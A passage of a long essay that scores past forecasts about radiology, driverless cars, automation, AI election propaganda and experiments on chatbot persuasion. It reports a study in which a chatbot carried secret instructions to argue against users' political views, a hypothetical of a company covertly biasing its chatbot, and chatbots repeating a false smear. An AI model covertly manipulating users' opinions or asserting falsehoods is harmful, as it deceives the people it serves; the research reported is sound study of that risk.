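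The physicist Gerard O'Neill, one of the futurists in Luu's review, had already noticed the pattern that the first generalization describes. He wrote around 1980 that most earlier futurists had overestimated social and political change and underestimated technology, including spaceflight. Trying to avoid their mistakes, he forecast that satellites would beam energy to Earth by 2000 and that people would be building many new space colonies every year by about 2010. Luu couldn't find any checkable forecast by O'Neill that had come true. O'Neill may have been right about his predecessors, but correcting for their errors led him to overestimate what industry would build.

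### "People should stop training radiologists now"

A futurist can also predict a technology correctly but be wrong about how people will use it. Patrick Dixon, another futurist in Luu's review, correctly predicted in 1998 that phone lines would become cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, made a similar but more consequential mistake. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said, "People should stop training radiologists now." According to The New Republic, he said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that "it might be 10 years."

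The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's forecast from his advice. The forecast was about reading medical images, which Hinton was qualified to judge. The advice depended on what else radiologists do, how many scans doctors order, and who is responsible for mistakes. In 2025 Hinton said he had been speaking only about image analysis.

Early results supported the forecast about images. CheXNet, released a year after Hinton's talk, could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025). But most such programs look for one condition in one kind of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. Some also lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy in hospitals that didn't supply their training data, according to Slashdot's summary of Mousa's article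 (*AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*). By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, but only 48% of radiologists used AI at all.

The ten years have passed, and the United States has about 10% more radiologists than in 2016. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports 7,469 open radiology jobs in May 2026 and an average salary of $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Government forecasters expect radiology employment to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

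The mix of tasks explains part of this. Radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also talk to other doctors, supervise scans, teach, and in some cases operate on patients. If AI did all the interpretation and nothing else changed, hospitals would need 64% as many radiologists. If the number of scans then rose and the other work rose with it, hospitals would be back to the original number once scans had increased by:

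(1 ÷ 0.64) − 1 ≈ 56%

Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because the population is aging and AI has made scans faster and cheaper. But in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz of Stanford explains that AI programs that flag possible problems can slow radiologists down, because someone has to check whether each problem is real.

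Rules and liability matter too. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Developers need new approval when they retrain a program, and malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover automatic diagnosis because one faulty program could harm many patients.

People in the field disagree about how much these rules hold AI back. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, head of New York City's public hospitals, who believes AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists." The article argues that AI isn't ready to do so safely or on a large scale. If Katz is right, Hinton misjudged regulation more than technology. AI systems have also been improving. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, notes that some can now write preliminary interpretations or suggest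 a diagnosis, so 2025 figures for single-purpose programs are a weaker guide to what AI can do.

In either case Hinton overestimated how soon AI would reduce the demand for radiologists. Training often takes five or six years, so following his advice would have cut off the supply of new radiologists in about 2022, in the middle of a shortage. The trainee doctor who wrote the article in The New Republic knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of forecasts like Hinton's.

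### Driverless cars

Kurzweil's vision of 2010 included self-driving cars. Companies that were actually building them made similar promises a few years later.

| Company and date | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels or pedals in commercial service in 2021 | Ford and its partner closed their driverless-car company, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017 | A robotaxi service in large cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise took paying passengers in San Francisco from 2022, and GM stopped funding the service in 2024 |
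| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar cars within two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | About 57,000 trips a day in early 2026, with all its cars |
| Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | First paid rides in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |

All four promises were too optimistic about when the companies would deploy the technology. Several years after the Jaguars were due, even Waymo, the most successful of the companies, was providing only about 6% of the daily trips it had promised.

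Rare events were a large part of the problem, because a car can handle thousands of ordinary trips and still fail when something unusual happens. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because regulators believed the company had withheld information about the accident.

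Developers also have trouble proving that a car is safe. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Accidents on American roads killed about 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. For 95% confidence, the chance of a car with that death rate completing n miles without a death has to fall to 5%:

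(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to provide enough evidence about fatal crashes. Less serious accidents are more common and provide evidence sooner, but collecting it still takes a large fleet, which regulators may not allow without that evidence. Cost was another obstacle. GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise before giving up, and each new city requires mapping, depots and staff who can remotely help cars that get stuck.

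Skeptics made the opposite mistake. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated forecasts in January 2018 and grades them every year, beginning with *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*. He expected no driverless taxi service to let passengers choose any pickup and drop-off point, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024, although its cars sometimes stop a short walk from the requested place. If that service counts, Brooks's date was about eight years too late.

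Kokotajlo also underestimated self-driving cars. When he wrote in August 2021 that they weren't coming soon, Waymo had already been carrying the public without drivers in part of the Phoenix area for ten months. By February 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. Chinese companies also run large services, and Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in late 2025.

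Whether Kokotajlo was wrong depends on what "coming" means. He underestimated how soon millions of people would be able to hail a driverless car, but was right that such cars wouldn't soon replace ordinary driving. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's total equaled about 20 minutes of American driving.

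### Frey and Osborne's 47%

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to take over many jobs, including driving. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two."

Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, with help from AI researchers. They described each occupation by nine qualities that make work hard to automate, such as originality, persuasion and manual dexterity. They then fitted a statistical model relating these qualities to the labels and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They called a job high-risk if its probability was above 70%.

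The 47% is therefore the share of workers in occupations that computers could probably take over, given the technology that Frey and Osborne expected. They said they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear, which would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance. Many later accounts left this out and treated the 47% as a forecast of unemployment.

Frey and Osborne's estimate was much too high if read as a forecast of unemployment. American employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and nearly 160 million in 2025. The estimate is harder to judge as a claim about what computers could do, and the second decade it covers doesn't end until 2033.

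Other economists thought the method exaggerated the risk because it treated each occupation as a single block. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) used a survey of what individual workers do and found that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk, since most people in occupations classed as automatable also do things that computers can't. Frey and Osborne gave accountants, for example, a 94% probability of automation, but the economist Christoph Herpfer points out in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article that spreadsheets had already taken over much of accountants' routine arithmetic and left them more time to give advice.

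Cost also limits automation. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Maja Svanberg and colleagues studied tasks that computer vision could perform, such as a baker checking ingredients. They estimated that only 23% of this work, measured by wages, would be worth automating at current prices.

The ranking of jobs did contain useful information. Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez (2021) used a later version of the risk measure to compare employment growth across occupations in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Employment in high-risk occupations still grew, but by 6%, compared with 18% in low-risk occupations.

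The ranking was least accurate for work that AI has since learned to do. Frey and Osborne gave cashiers a 97% probability of automation and taxi drivers 89%, but application developers and professional authors only about 4% each. Machines have been slower to take over routine physical and service work than Frey and Osborne expected, and were able to write text and code sooner.

### Employment since ChatGPT

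Gans compares radiologists to canaries in a coal mine. Their work seemed especially easy for AI to do, so if they are thriving, other workers should be fairly safe. One weakness of the comparison is that licenses and payment rules protect radiologists but not most office workers.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records covering millions of Americans up to July 2025. They found that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or growing. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and was much smaller or absent where they use it to help them do the tasks themselves.

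Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers within the same companies, so general cuts at struggling companies can't explain the result. The result also held when they left out technology companies. It is harder to rule out that employers had hired too many junior staff in exposed jobs during the pandemic and would have cut back anyway.

Studies of the whole workforce have found much smaller effects. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution (2025) found that the mix of American jobs changed only slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than it had when computers and the internet arrived, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their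 time, but Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 1%.

These findings are compatible, because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. A company can also respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners long before it dismisses anyone. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic (2026) found some evidence of this. Unemployment hadn't risen systematically among the most exposed workers, but young people seemed to be getting fewer new jobs in exposed occupations. Their results also fit Todd's finding of no large effect on overall employment.

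Some recent forecasts go much further. Dario Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, though Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that he has since put more emphasis on work that AI could change or expand. The payroll data support his view that entry-level workers would feel the effects first. But a relative decline of 13% in the most exposed occupations is far smaller than the loss he described, and the five-year period doesn't end until 2030.

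## AI propaganda in real elections

Elections take place on known dates, so many forecasts of how AI would affect them can already be checked. Researchers can measure how much AI content circulated before an election more easily than they can tell whether it changed any votes. People who warned about AI propaganda often didn't say whether they meant its spread or its effect on votes.

### What people forecast

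In June 2018 Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, made a bet, with a Manhattan cocktail as the prize, that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world before the end of the year. A deepfake is a recording, made with machine learning, in which someone seems to do or say something they never did. For her to win, the video had to get more than two million views before anyone debunked it, according to a *Wired* passage quoted in Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections?* (2018).

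Nobody seems to have found a deepfake from 2018 that met those terms, so the bet was an overestimate. A misleading video did cause a row that November, but making it didn't require AI. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* describes how someone sped up footage of the CNN reporter Jim Acosta, which changed how his arm movements looked.

Most later warnings are harder to score. Nesta's *Deepfake videos get weaponised* was a forecast for 2019, but a single malicious video anywhere could have made it true. The same year, OpenAI held back its best versions of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, partly because it feared people would use them to produce misinformation. We can read this as a forecast that a flood of false text would follow once anyone could run such a model. Meta released the far more powerful LLaMA in 2023, and several news outlets repeated the warning.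 After the 2024 elections, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that they had seen no evidence of anyone using LLaMA or any other language model to persuade voters on a large scale.

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk facing the world over the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and war between states, and said AI was making the problem worse. The ranking gave no probability, so it can't get a Brier score. Anyone defending it now would have to argue that false information did more harm over those two years than the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan.

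*What 2026 looks like* was more specific about how AI propaganda would work. In Kokotajlo's story, developers train models to win clicks, but they also poll random samples of people to find out which content moves opinion in the desired direction, and train the models on the results. Health campaigns try this on vaccine hesitancy in 2022, and political campaigns do it "a lot" before the 2024 election, which Kamala Harris wins in the story. AI accounts posing as ordinary people also boost much of the political content on Twitter and Reddit. What campaigns do, how many fake accounts there are, and whether any of it changes minds can each be checked separately.

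### What researchers counted in 2024

*Wired* kept a database of known uses of AI in the 2024 elections worldwide, and Kapoor and Narayanan went through all 78 cases. In 39 of them, nobody was trying to deceive anyone. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages for an AI clone of it to read aloud. Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters so that the government couldn't punish them for their reporting.

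The other 39 cases were deceptive, and four of them were financial scams. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars per case. This is a good argument about single fakes, but it doesn't address the 2021 scenario, in which campaigns produce huge numbers of variants and keep the ones that work. At $200 each, 10,000 variants would cost $2 million without AI and very little with it. A database of individual fakes wouldn't reveal such a campaign if one had taken place.

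The database also includes only cases that someone noticed and reported. Kapoor and Narayanan found the total surprisingly low and accept that many cases may be missing, though a similar list by the German Marshall Fund has only 133 entries. The database can also overcount, since one video listed as AI featured a hired actor. Kapoor and Narayanan weren't neutral, because they were checking their own prediction that AI wouldn't cause a "misinformation apocalypse".

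Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted only AI fakes that had gone viral. They confirmed 16 in the British general election (IET, *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections*, 2024) and found 11 in the French and EU elections combined (Europarabct). The American election had far more, but still a moderate number (Gilbert + Tobin, *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, 2024).

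In January 2025 the Alan Turing Institute told a parliamentary committee that it had found no conclusive evidence that AI content meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, gives two reasons. Misleading AI content was scarce compared with, for example, false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed it often already agreed with it. But the team worked from published reports and did not measure votes. It would have missed fakes in private chats and any text that nobody recognized as AI-generated.

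Stockwell did find other kinds of harm. People made pornographic deepfakes of female British politicians, several of whom said they felt distressed. One candidate received abuse because of a rumor that he didn't exist, which began because his profile picture looked AI-edited. Few of the forecasts mentioned either problem, although Nesta had asked what would happen once people could dismiss anything as fake.

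Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the content its fact-checkers rated as misinformation around that year's major elections. Because the total included misinformation on every subject, AI's share of political misinformation would have been somewhat higher. Fact-checkers also see only a small part of what people post. In January 2025 Meta announced it was ending its fact-checking program in the United States, so there is no comparable figure for the 2026 midterms.

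All these counts include only content that somebody recognized as AI-made, so they overrepresent bad fakes. Even so, they suggest that the larger forecasts were too high for 2024. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024), written for the Munich Security Conference, reached the same conclusion. It describes deepfake videos about Taiwan's outgoing president that were quickly exposed. The videos were part of what Microsoft called its first confirmed case of a state using AI material to influence a foreign election.

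### Slovakia, New Hampshire and Romania

Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes with a journalist. It was probably an AI fake. Slovakia restricts campaigning just before a vote, which made the recording harder to rebut. Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, with about 18% of the vote to Smer's 23%, and many foreign commentators called it the first election that a deepfake had swung.

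The claim became popular partly because exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead. But people answer exit polls after they vote, so a recording they had heard earlier can't explain why the polls and the result differed. Smer had also led most opinion polls for months. If the recording put Smer first by moving voters directly from Progressive Slovakia, about 2.5% of all voters would have had to switch within two days, or roughly one in eight of those who would otherwise have voted for Progressive Slovakia. Nobody can rule out a smaller effect.

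In January 2024, New Hampshire Democrats received a phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. A New Orleans street magician had made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. State officials estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 people received the call. Biden won by more than 50,000 votes, so the call couldn't have changed the winner even if every recipient was a Biden supporter who stayed home.

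AI was hardly necessary for the call, because everyone heard the same recording and a voice impersonator could have made it. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind it $6 million under rules that apply to such calls whether or not they use AI. PolitiFact says the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

Romania saw the largest political effect. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with single-digit support in most polls, won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024. The constitutional court annulled the result two days before the runoff. Declassified intelligence documents described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that had suddenly become active in the two weeks before the first round, along with undisclosed payments to influencers. Journalists later reported that money from a mainstream party had paid for part of the influencer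 campaign, so it is still disputed who was responsible.

The court mentioned AI in its ruling, but most of what the documents described was ordinary manipulation with fake accounts and paid promoters. Deepfakes played little part. But TikTok's recommendation algorithm is itself a form of AI, and Kokotajlo's scenario was as much about feeds as about language models. Romania is therefore some evidence for his forecast if AI propaganda is defined broadly, though it is poor evidence for the warnings about generated text and video.

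### The 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political ads, found that American campaigns bought only about $50,000 worth of AI advertising in the 2024 election cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Spending was much higher two years later.

| Date of count | AI ads found | Spending on those ads |
|---|---|---|
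| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million |
| September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million |
| October 2026 | 220 | over $137 million |
| After the election | – | $187 million |

The final total comes from an article by the journalism organization Poynter, which Deck (2026) summarizes in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The earlier totals come from the Wesleyan Media Project. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) explains that the project's coders followed news reports, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, and looked for signs of AI in the ads they were already tracking.

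This method misses a lot. By September, 69% of the ads it had found carried no disclaimer, and no federal law requires one. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, says in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that the team catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses. One obvious deepfake showed a Republican candidate in Maine holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back.

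The spending figures can also exaggerate AI's role, because they include the full cost of showing ads that were only partly made with AI. Campaigns buy many of their ads in the last weeks before an election anyway, which explains some of the growth during 2026. The 2024 figure may also be much too low if fewer people were looking for AI then. But even if the true amount that year was $5 million, a hundred times the published figure, spending would still have risen about 37-fold. In May, AI ads still accounted for only roughly 1% of the cycle's advertising.

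Kokotajlo predicted that campaigns would be using AI heavily by late 2024, about three years after he wrote. If the ads are a fair measure, heavy use took five years to arrive, for a pace multiplier of about 0.6. That overstates the forecast's accuracy, because the ads that drew the most attention were crude pictures of opponents, such as one of a candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. There is also little public evidence that campaigns trained models on opinion polls, the most important part of his forecast.

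About 90% of the AI ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. Democrats then won both houses of Congress by wide margins (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, WilmerHale, November 2026). This result gives no support to the idea that AI ads win elections, but it doesn't prove that the ads failed, because the Republicans might have done even worse without them.

Voters didn't turn to chatbots for political advice in large numbers. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that political questions made up between 5% and 18% of the queries in two collections of chatbot conversations. Most were requests for facts, such as the election date, and far fewer were about whom to vote for.

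More people see AI answers without looking for them than ask for them. In a survey cited by Xinhua, a political consultants' foundation found that about two in five voters had received election details through an AI search summary. So the 8% figure may be a fair count of people who chose to ask AI, but it underestimates how many people AI could influence.

### Foreign campaigns and a new way to spread falsehoods

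OpenAI reported in October 2026 that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 articles. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a researcher who says the articles seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. The operatives also posted AI-written comments on social media, but these appeared to attract little attention (*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, The Record, October 2026). The same report described a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, some of which led officials to issue denials.

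A company can report only the misuse it catches on its own products, and no company will see what operatives do with an open model on their own computers. Reports like OpenAI's therefore give a minimum for the number of campaigns, and they contain much more information about what the operatives produced than about whether readers believed it.

The clearest foreign deepfake of the midterms came from Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of sexual abuse. More than 850,000 people watched it in a day before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. That is less than half the audience Crootof's bet required. The group had made a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic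 candidate for vice president, in 2024.

A newer development came the next morning, when Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI summary in Google's search results repeated the false claim to people who asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of abuse. The chatbots had picked up the story from the internet before any reliable outlet published a rebuttal. It isn't clear that Storm-1516 planned this. But a reader who distrusts an anonymous post may trust an answer from Google, so chatbots can spread falsehoods as well as help people write them.

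### Why did AI propaganda seem to do so little?

Kokotajlo used to answer that governments, parties and companies were adopting the tools more slowly than he had feared. He told Collier that he now doubts this and is confused about the question. The advertising figures suggest that he was right about 2024 but that slow adoption doesn't explain 2026. If it were the only obstacle, the midterms should have brought clear signs of voters changing their minds, but so far there is evidence only that campaigns bought more AI ads.

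Campaigns may have adopted the easy part of the technology. Making a picture of an opponent takes minutes, whereas the method in the 2021 scenario requires measuring whether content changed a person's opinion and then training a model on the result. Kokotajlo calls this a substantial technical problem, and Collier adds that it is very hard to measure opinions quickly enough for such training. Companies have good data on whether users keep using a product and pay for it. Someone at OpenAI told Kokotajlo that its product teams were in effect training ChatGPT to maximize both, but that use of the method is commercial rather than political.

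Kapoor and Narayanan argue that propagandists already had what they needed. They cite an American fact-checking project that found seven times as many "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or selectively cut videos, as AI fakes in 2024. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes outnumbered AI fakes by more than 20 to one. PolitiFact reports that AI also didn't drive two of the biggest false stories of that year's American campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. This explanation fits 2024 well. By 2026, AI had become an easy way to make the same kind of material, so some of the growth in AI ads may come from AI replacing ordinary editing.

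People also seek out falsehoods that fit what they already believe, and producing more falsehoods doesn't give people more time to watch them. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore expect little effect even from better technology. They limit this argument mainly to close, polarized contests in which both sides already reach most voters. Stockwell sees more danger in local elections, where voters are less committed and fewer fact-checkers are watching. Propaganda that reaches only supporters could still matter if it makes them angry enough to vote, and one researcher PolitiFact interviewed thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties.

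Distribution limited AI propaganda in 2024. AI made it easier to produce a falsehood but not to get people to look at it, which is why the Iranian comments went mostly unread and why campaigns still pay millions to show their ads. This obstacle seems to be shrinking, since AI helped distribute both the Iranian articles and the Talarico video. If it keeps shrinking, the 2024 record will be a weak guide to later elections.

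Kokotajlo notes that technology companies stopped openly siding with the left. This helps explain why the internet didn't split in two, as he had forecast, since conservatives had less reason to build a separate one. But it can't explain why Russian or Iranian propaganda had so little visible effect, because looser moderation should have made that propaganda easier to spread.

Some of the error may also come from forecasters' incentives. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on generative AI and elections, attributes the alarm partly to competition for attention, political opportunism and sincere concern. It also warns that exaggerated claims could themselves reduce trust in democracy.

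AI propaganda may also have worked without anyone being able to see it. Kokotajlo says he has "huge error bars" on the size of the effect, which would be hard to measure. He often reads Reddit comments to learn what ordinary people think, although he knows that bots could have written them. He argues that a company that wanted to change opinions would give its chatbot a slight political bias rather than make it openly partisan, and that the bias would show up only in how users changed over many conversations. He doesn't think any company is doing this, partly because no employee has come forward to say so.

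Opinion polls can't show whether AI propaganda changed an election result, because propaganda that changed people's votes would also change what they told pollsters, and the polls would still match the result. Experiments can measure how far a chatbot moves opinions in a controlled setting, but not how many people saw AI propaganda in a real campaign. The platforms probably have some of that data, but Collier points out that X doesn't share it and has probably fired the team that would have collected it.

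## Experiments on how far AI changes political opinions

A forecast that AI will sway elections assumes that AI can change people's minds and that it will have the chance to change enough voters' minds. Researchers have tested the first assumption quite thoroughly, and they began testing the second in 2026.

### Arguing about policy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

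The average effect was 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the statement. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive features they tested would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Conversation moved people 41–52% more than reading a 200-word message from the same model.

One of the training methods closely resembles the one campaigns use in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models and made a small open model about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models, the gain was only about 0.6 points. The method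 therefore produces modest gains when researchers can pay people to report their opinions.

Many people had also warned that AI would persuade voters by tailoring its arguments to each of them. They overestimated the value of tailoring, since giving a model information about the participant increased its persuasive effect by less than half a point on average. Models were most persuasive when instructed to fill the conversation with facts and evidence.

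Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, against an average of 16%. But the inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people, because telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive.

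### Arguing about candidates

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether chatbots could also change how people planned to vote. More than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2–3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

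The team ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The table shows how many more people said they would vote for a candidate after talking with that candidate's chatbot than after talking with the opponent's.

| Country | Candidate | Difference in intended vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
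| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These figures are larger than the effect of a single chatbot, because they combine the gain from a chatbot supporting a candidate with the loss from one supporting the opponent. Comparing the same people before and after the conversation gives smaller gains of 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump.

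The American effects may be smaller because nearly everyone already had a firm opinion of Trump. In Massachusetts, where the team tested persuasion on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points on the 100-point scale. Facts mattered in these experiments too, as Poilievre's gain in Canada fell from 7.2 points to 2.5 when the team told the chatbot supporting him to avoid facts and evidence. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country.

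### Comparing AI with ads and people

Vargiu and Nai compare these results with a common estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point, and suggest that AI persuades on a different scale. Part of that gap may come from the experimental setting. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbot conversations, videos of a person making the case, and a placebo among 10,417 participants. In their second experiment, the videos were real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbots were no more persuasive than the videos, so ads are also persuasive when researchers pay people to watch them.

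Newer models have a clearer advantage over people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. Compared with a chat about a non-political topic, AI moved opinions by about 14 points, elite debaters by 8 and professional canvassers by 7. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000.

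AI's advantage apparently came from speed. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers made it write no more and no faster than a human typist, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether participants felt their partner had lied.

### How much of the effect lasts

Several teams questioned their participants again later.

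| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), policy | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, American candidates | 1 month | about a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), policy | 5 to 10 months | about 14% |

In the 2026 experiment, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. A campaign that held such conversations in the spring would therefore lose most of the benefit by a fall election. But some effect remained after a single conversation of about 15 minutes, so participants can't just have been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

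### Changing minds and prompting action

AI can also affect politics by getting people to act on opinions they already hold. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this with 14,779 British adults and real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

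Different methods worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among people who didn't.

Forecasters of AI propaganda focused mainly on changes in opinion, so they may have paid too little attention to turnout. In the American candidate experiment, people who talked with a chatbot that argued for their own side rated themselves about 2.5 points more likely to vote, on a 100-point scale. But voting takes more effort than signing an online petition, and nobody checked whether they voted.

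### Eight weeks of ordinary use

All these experiments presented people with an argument. The slight bias that Kokotajlo described would instead reach people while they used a chatbot for something else.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of the people with the ordinary version had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

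Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.49. On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion shifted answers by an estimated 1 percentage point and the open conversation by an estimated 21. The effect of hidden persuasion is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to twice the estimate.

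One reason for the difference is that basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw a mention. That share would have been higher without two features the researchers added after five weeks to encourage conversations about the economy.

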